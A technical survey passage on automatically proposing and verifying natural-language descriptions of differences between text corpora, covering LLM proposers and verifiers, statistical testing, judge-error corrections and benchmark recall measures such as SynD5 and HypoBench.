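Giving the model its mistakes and asking it to revise did not help on average. HypoGeniC did about five points better, perhaps because it keeps scores and can discard revisions that make things worse. Its successor, in the last row, also uses findings from published research on the task, which added another three points. Most models gained from these findings, but Qwen barely did.

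Learning from mistakes is risky when many of them are noise. Liu and colleagues also built artificial datasets with known rules, such as "students with an A in maths are admitted". HypoGeniC, running on a DeepSeek model, scored 93.8% for recovering a single rule without noise, but only 40.0% when the labels contained random errors. Once the model has found the correct rule, that rule fails only on texts with false labels. These texts can fill the store of mistakes, so the model has to look for a pattern in random errors.

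Overlapping corpora cause a similar problem even when every label is correct. Using "mentions lack of legroom" to tell the two airlines apart misclassifies 42% of reviews, mostly because many of the subsidiary's passengers wrote about something else. Some of those reviews may reveal a second difference, but not all of them will.

### Samples or prior knowledge

A proposer may not need the samples. A model told that it is comparing real and invented hotel reviews can suggest "uses exaggerated praise" from general knowledge. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) tested how much proposers rely on such knowledge by removing the samples from the prompt and leaving only the task description.

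Removing the samples made almost no difference to accuracy. With GPT-4o on five tasks, which included recognising funny Reddit posts and pneumonia in X-rays, the best of five descriptions had an average accuracy of 68.6% both with and without samples. HypoGeniC was slightly less accurate with samples (67.2%) than without them (68.7%), although the version without samples still received the accuracy of its earlier descriptions on labelled data. Even swapping the samples' labels barely changed the model's proposals.

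Samples helped more in the benchmark results. Adding them to the prompt raised average accuracy on the seven HypoBench tasks by nearly five points. Accuracy rose by eleven points for Qwen but fell slightly for DeepSeek. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement, since general knowledge helps more on some subjects than on others. In the artificial datasets, models with no samples recovered some of the planted rules about college admissions and shoe sales, but very few of those about voting or personality.

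Liu and colleagues also reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths were admitted. Three of the four models still found simple reversed rules, so they must have used the samples. When the rules were more complex, each model's average score fell below 15%.

A proposer that relies on general knowledge will tend to miss complicated or surprising differences, which are the ones a person would most need help to find. The user's goal may worsen this problem by making relevant descriptions easier to guess. A candidate that comes from general knowledge can still be correct, and the verifier checks it like any other.

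### Thousands of texts in one prompt

Current models can take in thousands of short texts at once, so the input limit that shaped the 2022 system has largely gone. The evidence so far suggests that this does not make proposals much better.

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 samples of 25, 50 or 100 texts from each corpus and asked directly for the differences. The corpora were summaries of congressional bills with planted differences in subject. Neither larger samples nor the newer model consistently improved the results, and direct prompting did worse than methods that first select features statistically from the whole corpus. Part of the test put direct prompting at a disadvantage, because only differences in social policy counted and one version of the prompt didn't mention this, but that doesn't explain why larger samples didn't consistently help.

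Larger samples also create a problem, because models don't use all parts of a long prompt equally. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts in a single prompt and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, applied to more of them. The correct label always applied to 1,100 texts and the other to 900. The researchers used only texts that two of the models had classified correctly when given them one at a time. A model that judged each text with just 90% accuracy and then counted would get the majority wrong about once in a billion tries.

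Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the texts, although order should not affect the answer. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders, and for some by about 90. The models generally did best when the majority texts came first, and over half did worst when those texts were in the middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 81.7%, but its accuracy still varied by 40 points. The effect also appeared with only 100 texts.

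Chen and colleagues then read the reasoning that four of the models wrote before giving 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, the model mainly went through texts from the start of the prompt and stopped within the first 200, although its instructions were to evaluate every text. They also gave three of the models prompts that stressed using all the texts, suggested counting in groups, or let the model write its own instructions. None of these prompts consistently improved accuracy.

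*Order Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Those prompts contained only a few examples, so a longer context window doesn't remove this sensitivity to order and may make it worse.

Like naming the more common label, proposing a difference requires a model to judge what is more common, in this case in one set of texts than in another. A proposer's prompt usually contains all the texts from A followed by all the texts from B. If the prompt has 1,000 texts from each corpus and the model relies mainly on the first 200, it uses almost nothing from B in the comparison. Because the two tasks differ, the figures above are not error rates for proposers, and newer models may also do better.

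Many short prompts with different random samples, as in the 2022 system, are therefore still a sensible choice. The order of the texts can affect the model's response to each prompt, but a text that comes late in one prompt may come early in another, or the researcher can swap the two corpora. Short prompts often miss rare differences, however. If 2% of the reviews in A describe an emergency landing, a random sample of 25 will contain none about 60% of the time and two or more only about 9% of the time, so the model will seldom have a pattern to notice. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, but this would only help if the model used the whole prompt.

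## How candidates are checked against many texts

Checking a candidate against hundreds or thousands of texts takes far more model calls than proposing it. It also adds a new kind of error, because the verifier is a language model and misreads some texts.

### Judging texts in pairs or one at a time

For the 2022 system, Zhong and colleagues used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, as the verifier. The question for each pair of texts was, for example, "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?", and the verifier answered it in both orders. Write R(s, x₁, x₀) for the reply when the question is whether text x₁ is more s than text x₀, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If x₁ comes from A and x₀ from B, the score for the pair is

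score = [R(s, x₁, x₀) − R(s, x₀, x₁) + 1] / 2

If a model always answered yes, every description would look perfect without the swap. The swap makes the model's two replies cancel, so every description gets ½, the same as guessing.

For one corpus pair, GPT-3 wrote the 60 candidates in only 60 completions, but scoring each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts took 60 × 400 × 2 = 48,000 calls to the verifier.

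The 2023 verifier, Flan-T5, read one text at a time and judged whether the predicate was true of it. Testing 60 candidates on 400 texts from each corpus would again take 48,000 calls, but each call would contain one text instead of two, so the order of the texts could not influence the reply. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on crowd workers' ratings of 3,138 combinations of a predicate and a text. For each problem, they used a version that had not been trained on ratings from that problem. The verifier ran for about two hours per problem on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. For images, the verifier can be CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture.

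A weak verifier can give a correct description a poor score. In 2022, the researchers tested their verifier on human-written descriptions of 54 classification datasets. Its accuracy at telling the two classes apart was well below 1, though larger verifiers did better. On a spam dataset, it could not reliably detect hyperlinks, which a line of code can do exactly. Using the verifier to choose the best five candidates from a GPT-3 model that had not been fine-tuned still raised the share of datasets with a description close to a human-written one from 7% to 31%.

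*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) returned to comparing texts in pairs, using two language models' answers to the same prompts and axes such as "formal to friendly". Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, read every pair in both orders. Each judge scored a pair 1 or −1 depending on which answer was further along the axis, and 0 if the answers tied or the verdict changed with the order. The system averaged the two judges' scores for each pair, rounded the result to a whole number, and then averaged over all pairs. It dropped any axis whose average was below 0.05. For a yes/no predicate, this average equals V, so the cut-off corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.525 at guessing which model wrote which answer.

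### Separating real differences from luck

Even a perfect verifier gives a score that depends on which texts it judged. Suppose 60 unrelated candidates are each true of 30% of the texts in both corpora, so every true V is zero. If the verifier judges 400 texts from each corpus, each measured V has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of the 60 will typically show a V of about 0.075 by luck. Choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same texts therefore overstates the difference, which is why held-out data is used.

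The 2023 system ran a t-test on Flan-T5's answers for each candidate. The test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the corpora did not differ. The system dropped candidates with a p-value above 0.001.

This first test used the same half of each corpus that the proposer's samples came from, so the texts used to generate a candidate were also used to test it. The few texts in the prompts make little difference when that half contains thousands.

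The researchers then had people check selected descriptions on the held-out half. Three crowd workers read each text and rated whether the description fit it, choosing "certainly yes" (1), "likely yes" (0.75), "neutral" (0.5), "likely no" (0.25) or "certainly no" (0). They could also answer that the question was confusing, which counted as two scores of 0.5 and pulled the average towards the middle. The researchers told workers not to give credit for something merely related. For example, a review that praises the staff should not count as mentioning a good breakfast.

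Checking 21 descriptions this way, with fewer than 200 texts each, cost about $1,500, or roughly $70 per description. At that price, checking all 3,296 descriptions the system produced would have cost over $230,000.

### Many tests at once

Testing many descriptions produces false alarms, just as testing many words does. The strict cut-off of 0.001 keeps them few even across many tests. If the 2023 system proposed 60 candidates in each direction for all 675 problems, it ran 81,000 tests, and about 81 candidates would have passed by chance if no corpora differed. That is a small fraction of the 3,296 that did pass, so chance was probably not the main source of false descriptions. Methods based on sparse autoencoders, which may test thousands of features at once, need similar protection.

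For the 21 human checks, Zhong and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false descriptions among those kept. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m descriptions by p-value, from smallest to largest.
2. Give the description in position k a limit of (k/m) × 10%, where 10% is the chosen false discovery rate.
3. Find the last description whose p-value is within its limit, and keep it and everything above it.

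If all m descriptions were false, about m × t of them would have p-values below a cut-off t. The second step limits t to at most (k/m) × 10%, where k is the number of descriptions that pass, so m × t is at most a tenth of k.

The table lists the 13 descriptions that the researchers kept, some in shortened form, with the limits for m = 21.

| Texts compared | Description, more often true of the first | V, model | V, crowd workers | p, crowd workers | Limit |
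|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy moments of women and men | mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Headlines from 2020 and 2019 | discusses coronavirus | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Obama's and Trump's speeches on immigrants | argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| A cluster of Wikipedia text and the rest | references pop culture | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.0003 | 0.019 |
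| Reviews of Air Canada's subsidiary and Air Canada | mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Arguments that only one of two models classified correctly | uses positive language | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Test items that only one of two other models got right | has an informal tone | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Sentences from two language-inference datasets | involves physical activity | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
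| Trump's and Obama's speeches on immigrants | refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| Lyrics from the 1980s and 1970s | references violence | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| A cluster of poems and the rest | uses vivid imagery | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.052 |
| Tweets by bots and by people | contains business keywords | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| Headlines from 2010 and 2014 | mentions disasters and crimes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.070 | 0.062 |

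The thirteenth description, in the last row, is above its limit, while the other 12 are well within theirs. Zhong and colleagues reported a cut-off of 7% for a false discovery rate of 10%, but the standard procedure keeps only 12 of the 21 descriptions at that rate. Keeping the thirteenth would require raising the rate to about 11.4%.

The share of the system's 3,296 descriptions that are real could be much lower than the 62% (13 out of 21) found in the sample, because the researchers picked those 21 by hand. They chose descriptions that were relevant, represented typical uses, needed no expert knowledge and seemed likely to reach a small p-value with few texts.

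The eight rejected descriptions may still be true. The p-value for "mentions lack of legroom" implies a standard error of about 0.05. With a standard error that large, a description with a true V of 0.05 would fail the test about 70% of the time. Estimating precision would require a random sample of the system's output, including the descriptions that looked weak.

### What the verifier's mistakes do to validity

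A small p-value rules out luck in the choice of texts, but it doesn't show that the verifier read them correctly. Two numbers describe a verifier's mistakes on a predicate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of texts satisfying the predicate to which it answers yes, and its *specificity* is the share of the other texts to which it answers no. If a share p of corpus A truly satisfies the predicate, the verifier will answer yes to

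measured share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)
= (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The same holds for corpus B, with q in place of p. If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both corpora, the last term cancels when we subtract, which leaves

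measured V = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true V

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the text. In the legroom example, the true shares are 40% and 24%. A verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would answer yes to 48% of the reviews in the first group and 36.8% in the second. The measured V would be 0.112, which is 0.7 times the true 0.16. Error rates that are the same for both groups therefore make differences look smaller, but they can't create a difference, and they can't reverse one as long as J is positive.

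Unequal error rates can do both. Suppose 24% of each airline's reviews mention lack of legroom, so the true V is zero, and the sensitivity is still 0.9. The subsidiary's passengers often complain about narrow seats, which the verifier misclassifies as complaints about legroom, so its specificity is 0.80 for the subsidiary and 0.95 for the parent. It will answer yes to 36.8% of the subsidiary's reviews and 25.4% of the parent's. The measured V is 0.114, slightly more than in the example with a real difference. Checking more texts makes this false difference more statistically significant. With 5,000 reviews from each airline, it is about 12 standard errors from zero, and a t-test would give an extremely small p-value.

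*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which language-model judges reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 4.8 percentage points more of the biology questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro than Qwen 2.5 7B did. But when other language models marked the answers, Gemma appeared to be behind, by 12.7 points with one judge and 11.5 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In corpus comparison terms, the predicate was "is correct" and V had the wrong sign.

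Such errors seem to be common. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label applies more often to one group of texts than to another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using several prompts. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences found with human labels and reversed the direction of another 4%.

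GPT-4o and the other models in that study are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Some of the false alarms may also have been small real differences that there were too few human labels to confirm, since false alarms were most frequent when the human result was close to significant. But labels assigned at random gave false alarms in only 8% of cases. The models' errors must therefore often have differed between the groups, because errors that affected both groups equally would mainly have made real differences harder to detect.

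Baumann and colleagues also found that selectively choosing among the models and prompts they tested could produce a false significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference. Fixing the verifier and its prompt before seeing any results is therefore safer.

### Why the model found larger differences than people did

All 13 descriptions in the table have a higher V by the model's judgment than by the crowd workers'. The average is 0.29 for the model and 0.12 for the crowd, and for Obama's speeches the figures are 0.35 and 0.16. If the crowd workers were right and the model made equal errors in both corpora, the model's figures would be lower than the crowd's, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

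The selection of the 21 descriptions probably contributed to the lower figure from human checks. The researchers used the model's V to pick descriptions that seemed likely to reach a small p-value, so they were more likely to choose a description that the verifier overrated than one it underrated.

The verifier may also have accepted texts that were only related to a predicate. For example, the verifier gave "contains business keywords" a V of 0.35 for tweets by bots, while the crowd gave it 0.08, possibly because the verifier answered yes to any tweet that looked like advertising. Testing this would require reading the tweets on which the verifier and the crowd disagreed.

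But part of the gap could come from the crowd workers. If they always chose "likely yes" instead of "certainly yes", and "likely no" instead of "certainly no", V would be half as large. Careless answers would also bring V closer to zero, by the same formula as for a verifier with equal errors. The true values may therefore lie between the two columns.

The model was better at ranking the descriptions. The rank correlation between its V and the crowd's was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 13 descriptions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation also covers only descriptions that passed every earlier filter, so it is weak evidence of how well the verifier separates good candidates from bad ones in the full list. The model's V is reasonable for deciding which candidates to check first, but it is a poor estimate of how large a difference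 is.

### Agreement between judges

Using a second judge is a cheap way to find predicates that are hard to apply. The share of texts on which two judges agree can mislead, though, because judges who both nearly always answer no will agree on almost everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept their own share of yes answers but gave them to random texts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 reviews:

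| | "mentions lack of legroom" | "describes an emergency landing" |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges answer yes | 20 | 1 |
| Only the first answers yes | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second answers yes | 10 | 4 |
| Both answer no | 60 | 91 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.16 |

For legroom, each judge answers yes to 30 of the 100 reviews, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. The judges agree more often about emergency landings, but of the nine reviews for which at least one judge answers yes, both answer yes for only one.

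VibeCheck drops any axis on which its two judges have a kappa below 0.2. This threshold is low, and the legroom predicate would pass it easily, though the emergency landing predicate would not. The filter removes descriptions that the judges interpret differently, but it can't detect a mistake they share. If both judges confuse narrow seats with lack of legroom, kappa will be high and V will still be wrong. High agreement between people doesn't guarantee correct conclusions either. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often model labels led to a wrong conclusion.

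### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Human labels for a small sample can show how often the verifier is wrong and allow a correction. The oldest method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator from 1978, reverses the formula for the measured share:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first legroom example, the correction turns 48% back into 40% and 36.8% back into 24%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1 for a single share requires about 200 human labels. V is less certain than a single share because it is the difference between two.

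The human labels could also be used alone to estimate the share. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate from the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited texts for the model to judge. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the model.

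Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates stay the same across sets of texts, which would allow one set of human labels to serve for both corpora. This assumption is risky when the corpora differ in topic or style, as they usually do. In Fiedler's biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models increased a false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Estimating the rates separately removed most of the bias, but the confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

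A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the model to adjust them:

estimate = human share in the labelled sample + λ × (model share in all texts − model share in the labelled sample)

Suppose the verifier answers yes to 48% of all the subsidiary's reviews. In a random sample of 100, it answers yes to 50 and people answer yes to 41. The sample seems to contain slightly too many complaints about legroom, so with λ = 1 the estimate for the subsidiary is 0.41 + (0.48 − 0.50) = 0.39. If the same steps give 0.25 for the parent airline, V is 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14. The weight λ depends on how informative the verifier is. If the verifier is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

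Fiedler found that a version of this method with separate labels for each model was the most reliable of those tested. In biology it correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. For comparing two corpora, the human labels should come from random samples of both.

Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, simply mixing human and model labels gave false alarms in at least 30% of cases. One correction method reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but corrections raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave about 10% false alarms. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that included model labels.

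Each predicate needs its own human labels, because a verifier that recognises complaints about legroom may be poor at recognising vivid imagery. Labelling 100 texts from each corpus for all 60 candidates would take 12,000 human judgments, even with one person per text. Using the verifier to narrow the list to five candidates first would reduce this to 1,000.

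## How precision and recall are measured

V and a p-value apply to one description at a time, but a user also needs to know how good the whole list is. *Precision* is the share of reported differences that are real, and *recall* is the share of real differences that the system reports.

Suppose the reviews of two airlines differ in eight ways and a system reports five descriptions. Four are true, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. But two of those four, "mentions lack of legroom" and "complains of having no space for their legs", describe the same difference. The list covers three of the eight differences, so recall is 3/8, or about 38%. If the system reported 20 descriptions, of which ten were true and covered six differences, recall would rise to 75% and precision would fall to 50%.

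Researchers can estimate precision on any corpus pair by checking a random sample of the reported descriptions. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires knowing the total number of real differences, including those nobody has noticed. That number also isn't well defined, because complaints about legroom and about narrow seats could count as one difference or two, and in large corpora almost any predicate has a V slightly above or below zero. Comparing two systems' lists would reveal only some of the differences that one system found and the other missed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, propose several measures of how good a reported difference is, and acknowledge that none can detect true differences that a method failed to report.

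Researchers measure recall on corpora where they know at least one difference, either because someone described it earlier or because they planted it.

### Fifty-four datasets with human descriptions

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues used differences that people had already described. They took 54 datasets built for yes/no classification of texts by properties such as topic, grammaticality and stance. Each dataset came with an average of 2.2 human-written descriptions of its "yes" texts. The "yes" texts became corpus A and the rest became corpus B.

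The researchers tested five versions of their system and took the top five descriptions from each version for each dataset, 1,350 in all. They rated every one by hand without knowing which version had written it. "Is related to sports" had the same meaning as "is about sports", and "is about sports team" was close. "People needs shelter" was only correlated with "there is an earthquake". Anything else was unrelated. Only the best of the five ratings counted, which gave these numbers of datasets:

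| Version | Same | Close | Correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| with a verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| with a verifier and fine-tuning | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| the same, with 175 billion parameters | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| able only to repeat training descriptions | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

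Adding the verifier let the system succeed on 13 more datasets, fine-tuning added 16 more, and the larger proposer added 8. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the steps. They did not test a fine-tuned proposer without a verifier, so the verifier may account for more or fewer than 13 of the final system's successes. If descriptions rated "close" don't count as successes, the best version's score drops from 76% to 57%. With 54 datasets, each percentage has a standard error of up to about seven points.

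The 76% is a kind of recall, measuring how often the system finds one known difference in five attempts. It is a poor measure of precision, because the 41 successes could have come from as few as 41 good descriptions out of 270, or 15%, though the true share was probably higher.

A description that doesn't match the human one may also be correct. For example, the SUBJ dataset is supposed to separate subjective from objective sentences, but the paper's system described it as movie reviews against plot summaries, which is how its creators had built it. In many later papers, researchers used SUBJ to test whether models recognise subjectivity, apparently without knowing how it was built. An evaluation that accepts only the human description would lower the system's score for this correct answer.

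Rating 1,350 descriptions by hand is slow, so the researchers also tried BERTscore, an automatic measure of how similar two phrases are. All five versions scored between 0.899 and 0.930. The version that could only repeat training descriptions scored higher (0.916) than the untuned version with a verifier (0.907), although the untuned version did better in the hand ratings, by 17 datasets to 10. Later tests mostly use a language model to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

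### A wanted difference and a distractor

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, a set of 300 synthetic problems with planted differences. GPT-4 and Claude wrote 54,000 texts to specification, such as a French rap about a sports team recruiting athletes. In each problem, the two corpora differ in two of three respects: topic, genre and language. One difference is relevant to the user's goal and holds for 60%, 80% or 100% of corpus A. The other is a distractor that separates the corpora completely. For example, if the goal concerns topic and the distractor is language, "is in English" is a true and easily noticed difference, but it counts as wrong because it is irrelevant to the goal.

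The system gives a single answer, and Claude 1.3 judges whether it is equivalent to the planted difference. With a verifier, the answer is the candidate with the highest V. Without one, it is a random candidate. With GPT-4 as the proposer, accuracy was:

| | With verifier | Without verifier |
|---|---|---|
| With goal | 27% | 8% |
| Without goal | 15% | 5% |

The verifier added 19 points when the proposer was given the goal and 10 when it was not. This makes sense because a verifier that ranks candidates by V will select the distractor if the proposer generates it.

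The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Claude's instructions gave "has a topic of the sports" and "has a topic of sports team recruiting new members" as an example of related but not equivalent descriptions. Many planted topics were this narrow, so a true but broader description did not count. When related answers also counted, the 27% score rose to 53%. That standard may be too lenient, since a system without the goal then scored 43%. The choice of judge mattered less, as using an older OpenAI model lowered the 27% score to 23%.

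Zhong and colleagues made another version of the problems from real *New York Times* articles, which differed in location and in broad topics such as politics and arts. GPT-4 scored 55% on this version, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 scored 61%. Both had scored 27% on the original problems, so the stronger proposer was not clearly better on either version.

All these models are now several generations old. SynD5 also has only ten texts in each corpus, all of which fit in one prompt, so it tests whether a system can name the right difference but not whether it can notice one among thousands of texts.

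### Matching a list to the answers

With several planted differences, someone has to decide which reported description corresponds to which. Zhong and colleagues (2024) score each pair in two ways. For *surface similarity*, GPT-4 reads the two phrases and gives 1 if they mean the same, 0.5 if they are related and 0 if they are not. The other score, F1, ignores the wording and compares the texts that the two predicates pick out:

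F1 = 2 × (texts that satisfy both) / (texts that satisfy the reported predicate + texts that satisfy the known one)

F1 is 1 if both predicates pick out exactly the same texts and 0 if they share none. These examples come from a test on encyclopedia entries sorted into known categories:

| Known category | Share of texts | Reported predicate | Share of texts | Surface similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
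| politics | 6% | a political figure | 6% | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| artist | 7% | music | 12% | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| film | 6% | film | 7% | 1 | 0.91 |

Nearly every entry about politics in this collection was about a politician, although "politics" and "a political figure" differ in meaning. "Artist" and "music" also score 0.5 for meaning, but only about 3.5% of the entries satisfied both. The identical phrases in the last row have an F1 below 1, probably because the dataset's labels determined one set of texts and a language model's judgments determined the other.

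F1 and surface similarity can disagree completely. In a SynD5 problem where every text in A is in English and about sport, and every text in B is in French and about art, "is in English" and "is about sport" pick out exactly the same texts. If one is predicted and the other is the reference, F1 is 1 and surface similarity is 0. Phrases can also sound right but match the wrong texts. On a collection of news articles, prompting a model for categories scored 0.60 on surface similarity, almost the same as the researchers' full method at 0.62, but its F1 was 0.43, compared with 0.86 for the full method.

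The researchers score a whole list with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. Without the one-to-one restriction, one vague description can be counted as a match several times. In the encyclopedia test, "a specific species of plant or animal" was the best match for both "animal" (F1 of 0.65) and "plant" (0.68). Under one-to-one matching, it counts for only one of them, and the other has to be paired with an unused description.

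In these tests, the system usually has to produce exactly as many descriptions as there are known differences. Each difference it misses then leaves one wrong description in the list, so precision and recall are equal. A user with real corpora doesn't know how many differences to ask for.

### Recovery rates in newer benchmarks

HypoBench, a 2025 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 194 datasets, nearly all of them synthetic. To make a synthetic dataset, the researchers choose features, such as opposing corporate tax cuts, and a rule that turns them into a label, such as how someone will vote. They then produce texts that express the features. A system receives only the texts and labels, so it has to identify which features matter before it can infer the rule.

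For the synthetic datasets, where they know the true rule, Liu and colleagues measure recovery with the *hypothesis discovery rate*:

discovery rate = share of true features found × average correctness of their stated relationship to the label

GPT-4o rates each relationship from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four true features, and the system finds three, with relationships rated 1, 1 and 0.5. The discovery rate is 3/4 × 2.5/3 = 0.625. The 3s cancel, leaving 2.5 out of a possible 4. The score is recall with partial credit, so adding false descriptions to the list does not lower it. Liu and colleagues use this score alongside their primary measure, how accurately a model labels new texts using the descriptions.

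On 100 examples, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's with a kappa of 0.71 on whether a feature matched and 0.64 on the relationship. Two people agreed with each other with kappas of 0.80 and 0.86, respectively.

HypoGeniC's score for recovering a single rule was 93.8%, but scores were lower on harder datasets. When the rule combined up to four conditions, the best of four models recovered 38.8%. Irrelevant features in the texts reduced DeepSeek's score to 38.3% and GPT-4o-mini's to 41.7%. All four models also did worse when a text implied a feature without stating it.

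Oddly, combining two conditions seemed easier than using one. Qwen's score rose from 81.3% to 93.8%, and Llama's from 87.5% to 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models are good at detecting interactions between two features. But all four figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from very few datasets, and the increases could be due to chance.

Scores depended as much on the subject as on the difficulty. On the easiest datasets, several models recovered every rule about college admissions or shoe sales, but the best scores were 66.7% for voting and 48.3% for personality. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 52% on a subset of the synthetic datasets, though it too is now well behind the best models.

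The 2026 test by Xu and colleagues used real summaries of congressional bills and planted differences by choosing which bills went into each corpus. For each of six topics, bills on one subtopic went into corpus A and bills on another went into corpus B. For health, the subtopics might be mental health and the drug industry. Only the three differences in social policy counted. Social policy made up half of A in the easiest version and a fifth in the hardest.

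Xu and colleagues also measured what very good and very poor methods would score. For the upper reference, GPT-4.1 received 20 texts from the two sides of each planted difference, so it only had to put the difference into words. For the lower reference, it received 20 texts split arbitrarily into two groups.

| Method | Surface similarity, half | F1, half | Surface similarity, a fifth | F1, a fifth |
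|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the right texts | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Statistical selection, told which topics matter | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Statistical selection | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Direct prompting, not told which topics matter | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Given arbitrary groups | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The useful range on this test is therefore roughly 0.3 to 0.7, rather than 0 to 1. A surface similarity of 0.39 is hardly better than describing arbitrary groups of bills, so it does not mean a recall of 39%. Direct prompting did even worse than that in the hardest version, probably because it reported real differences in government and economic policy, which earned no credit.

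Recovery was much higher in a test on the outputs of language models. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its answers with its answers without the instruction. Their system wrote one description for each of 35 groups of prompts on other subjects. They ran this test four times per persona, and in each of the 144 runs, at least one description matched the persona.

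Allowing 35 attempts makes this a much easier standard than one answer per problem. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a matching description. The other descriptions were mostly related but less specific, and they still distinguished the two models well. The researchers had also selected the 36 personas as concrete enough to show up in free-form answers.

### What planted differences leave out

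Every planted difference starts as a phrase, so a short phrase can always describe it. This may not be true of differences between real corpora, and the ones that are hardest to put into words can't appear in these tests. Most planted differences are also strong. In SynD5, the wanted difference holds for at least 60% of corpus A, while the real differences that crowd workers confirmed for the 2023 system had an average V of 0.12. Good recall on strong differences may not carry over to weak ones. Liu and colleagues say that their synthetic results diagnose particular weaknesses and do not predict performance on real problems.

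A planted difference can also fail to show up in the outputs. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, and neither of their two methods reported the assumption. When they checked the answers, they found that none stated it and that few of the test prompts gave the model a reason to. A description of the outputs can't include something that hardly affects them, so counting this as a miss would understate recall.

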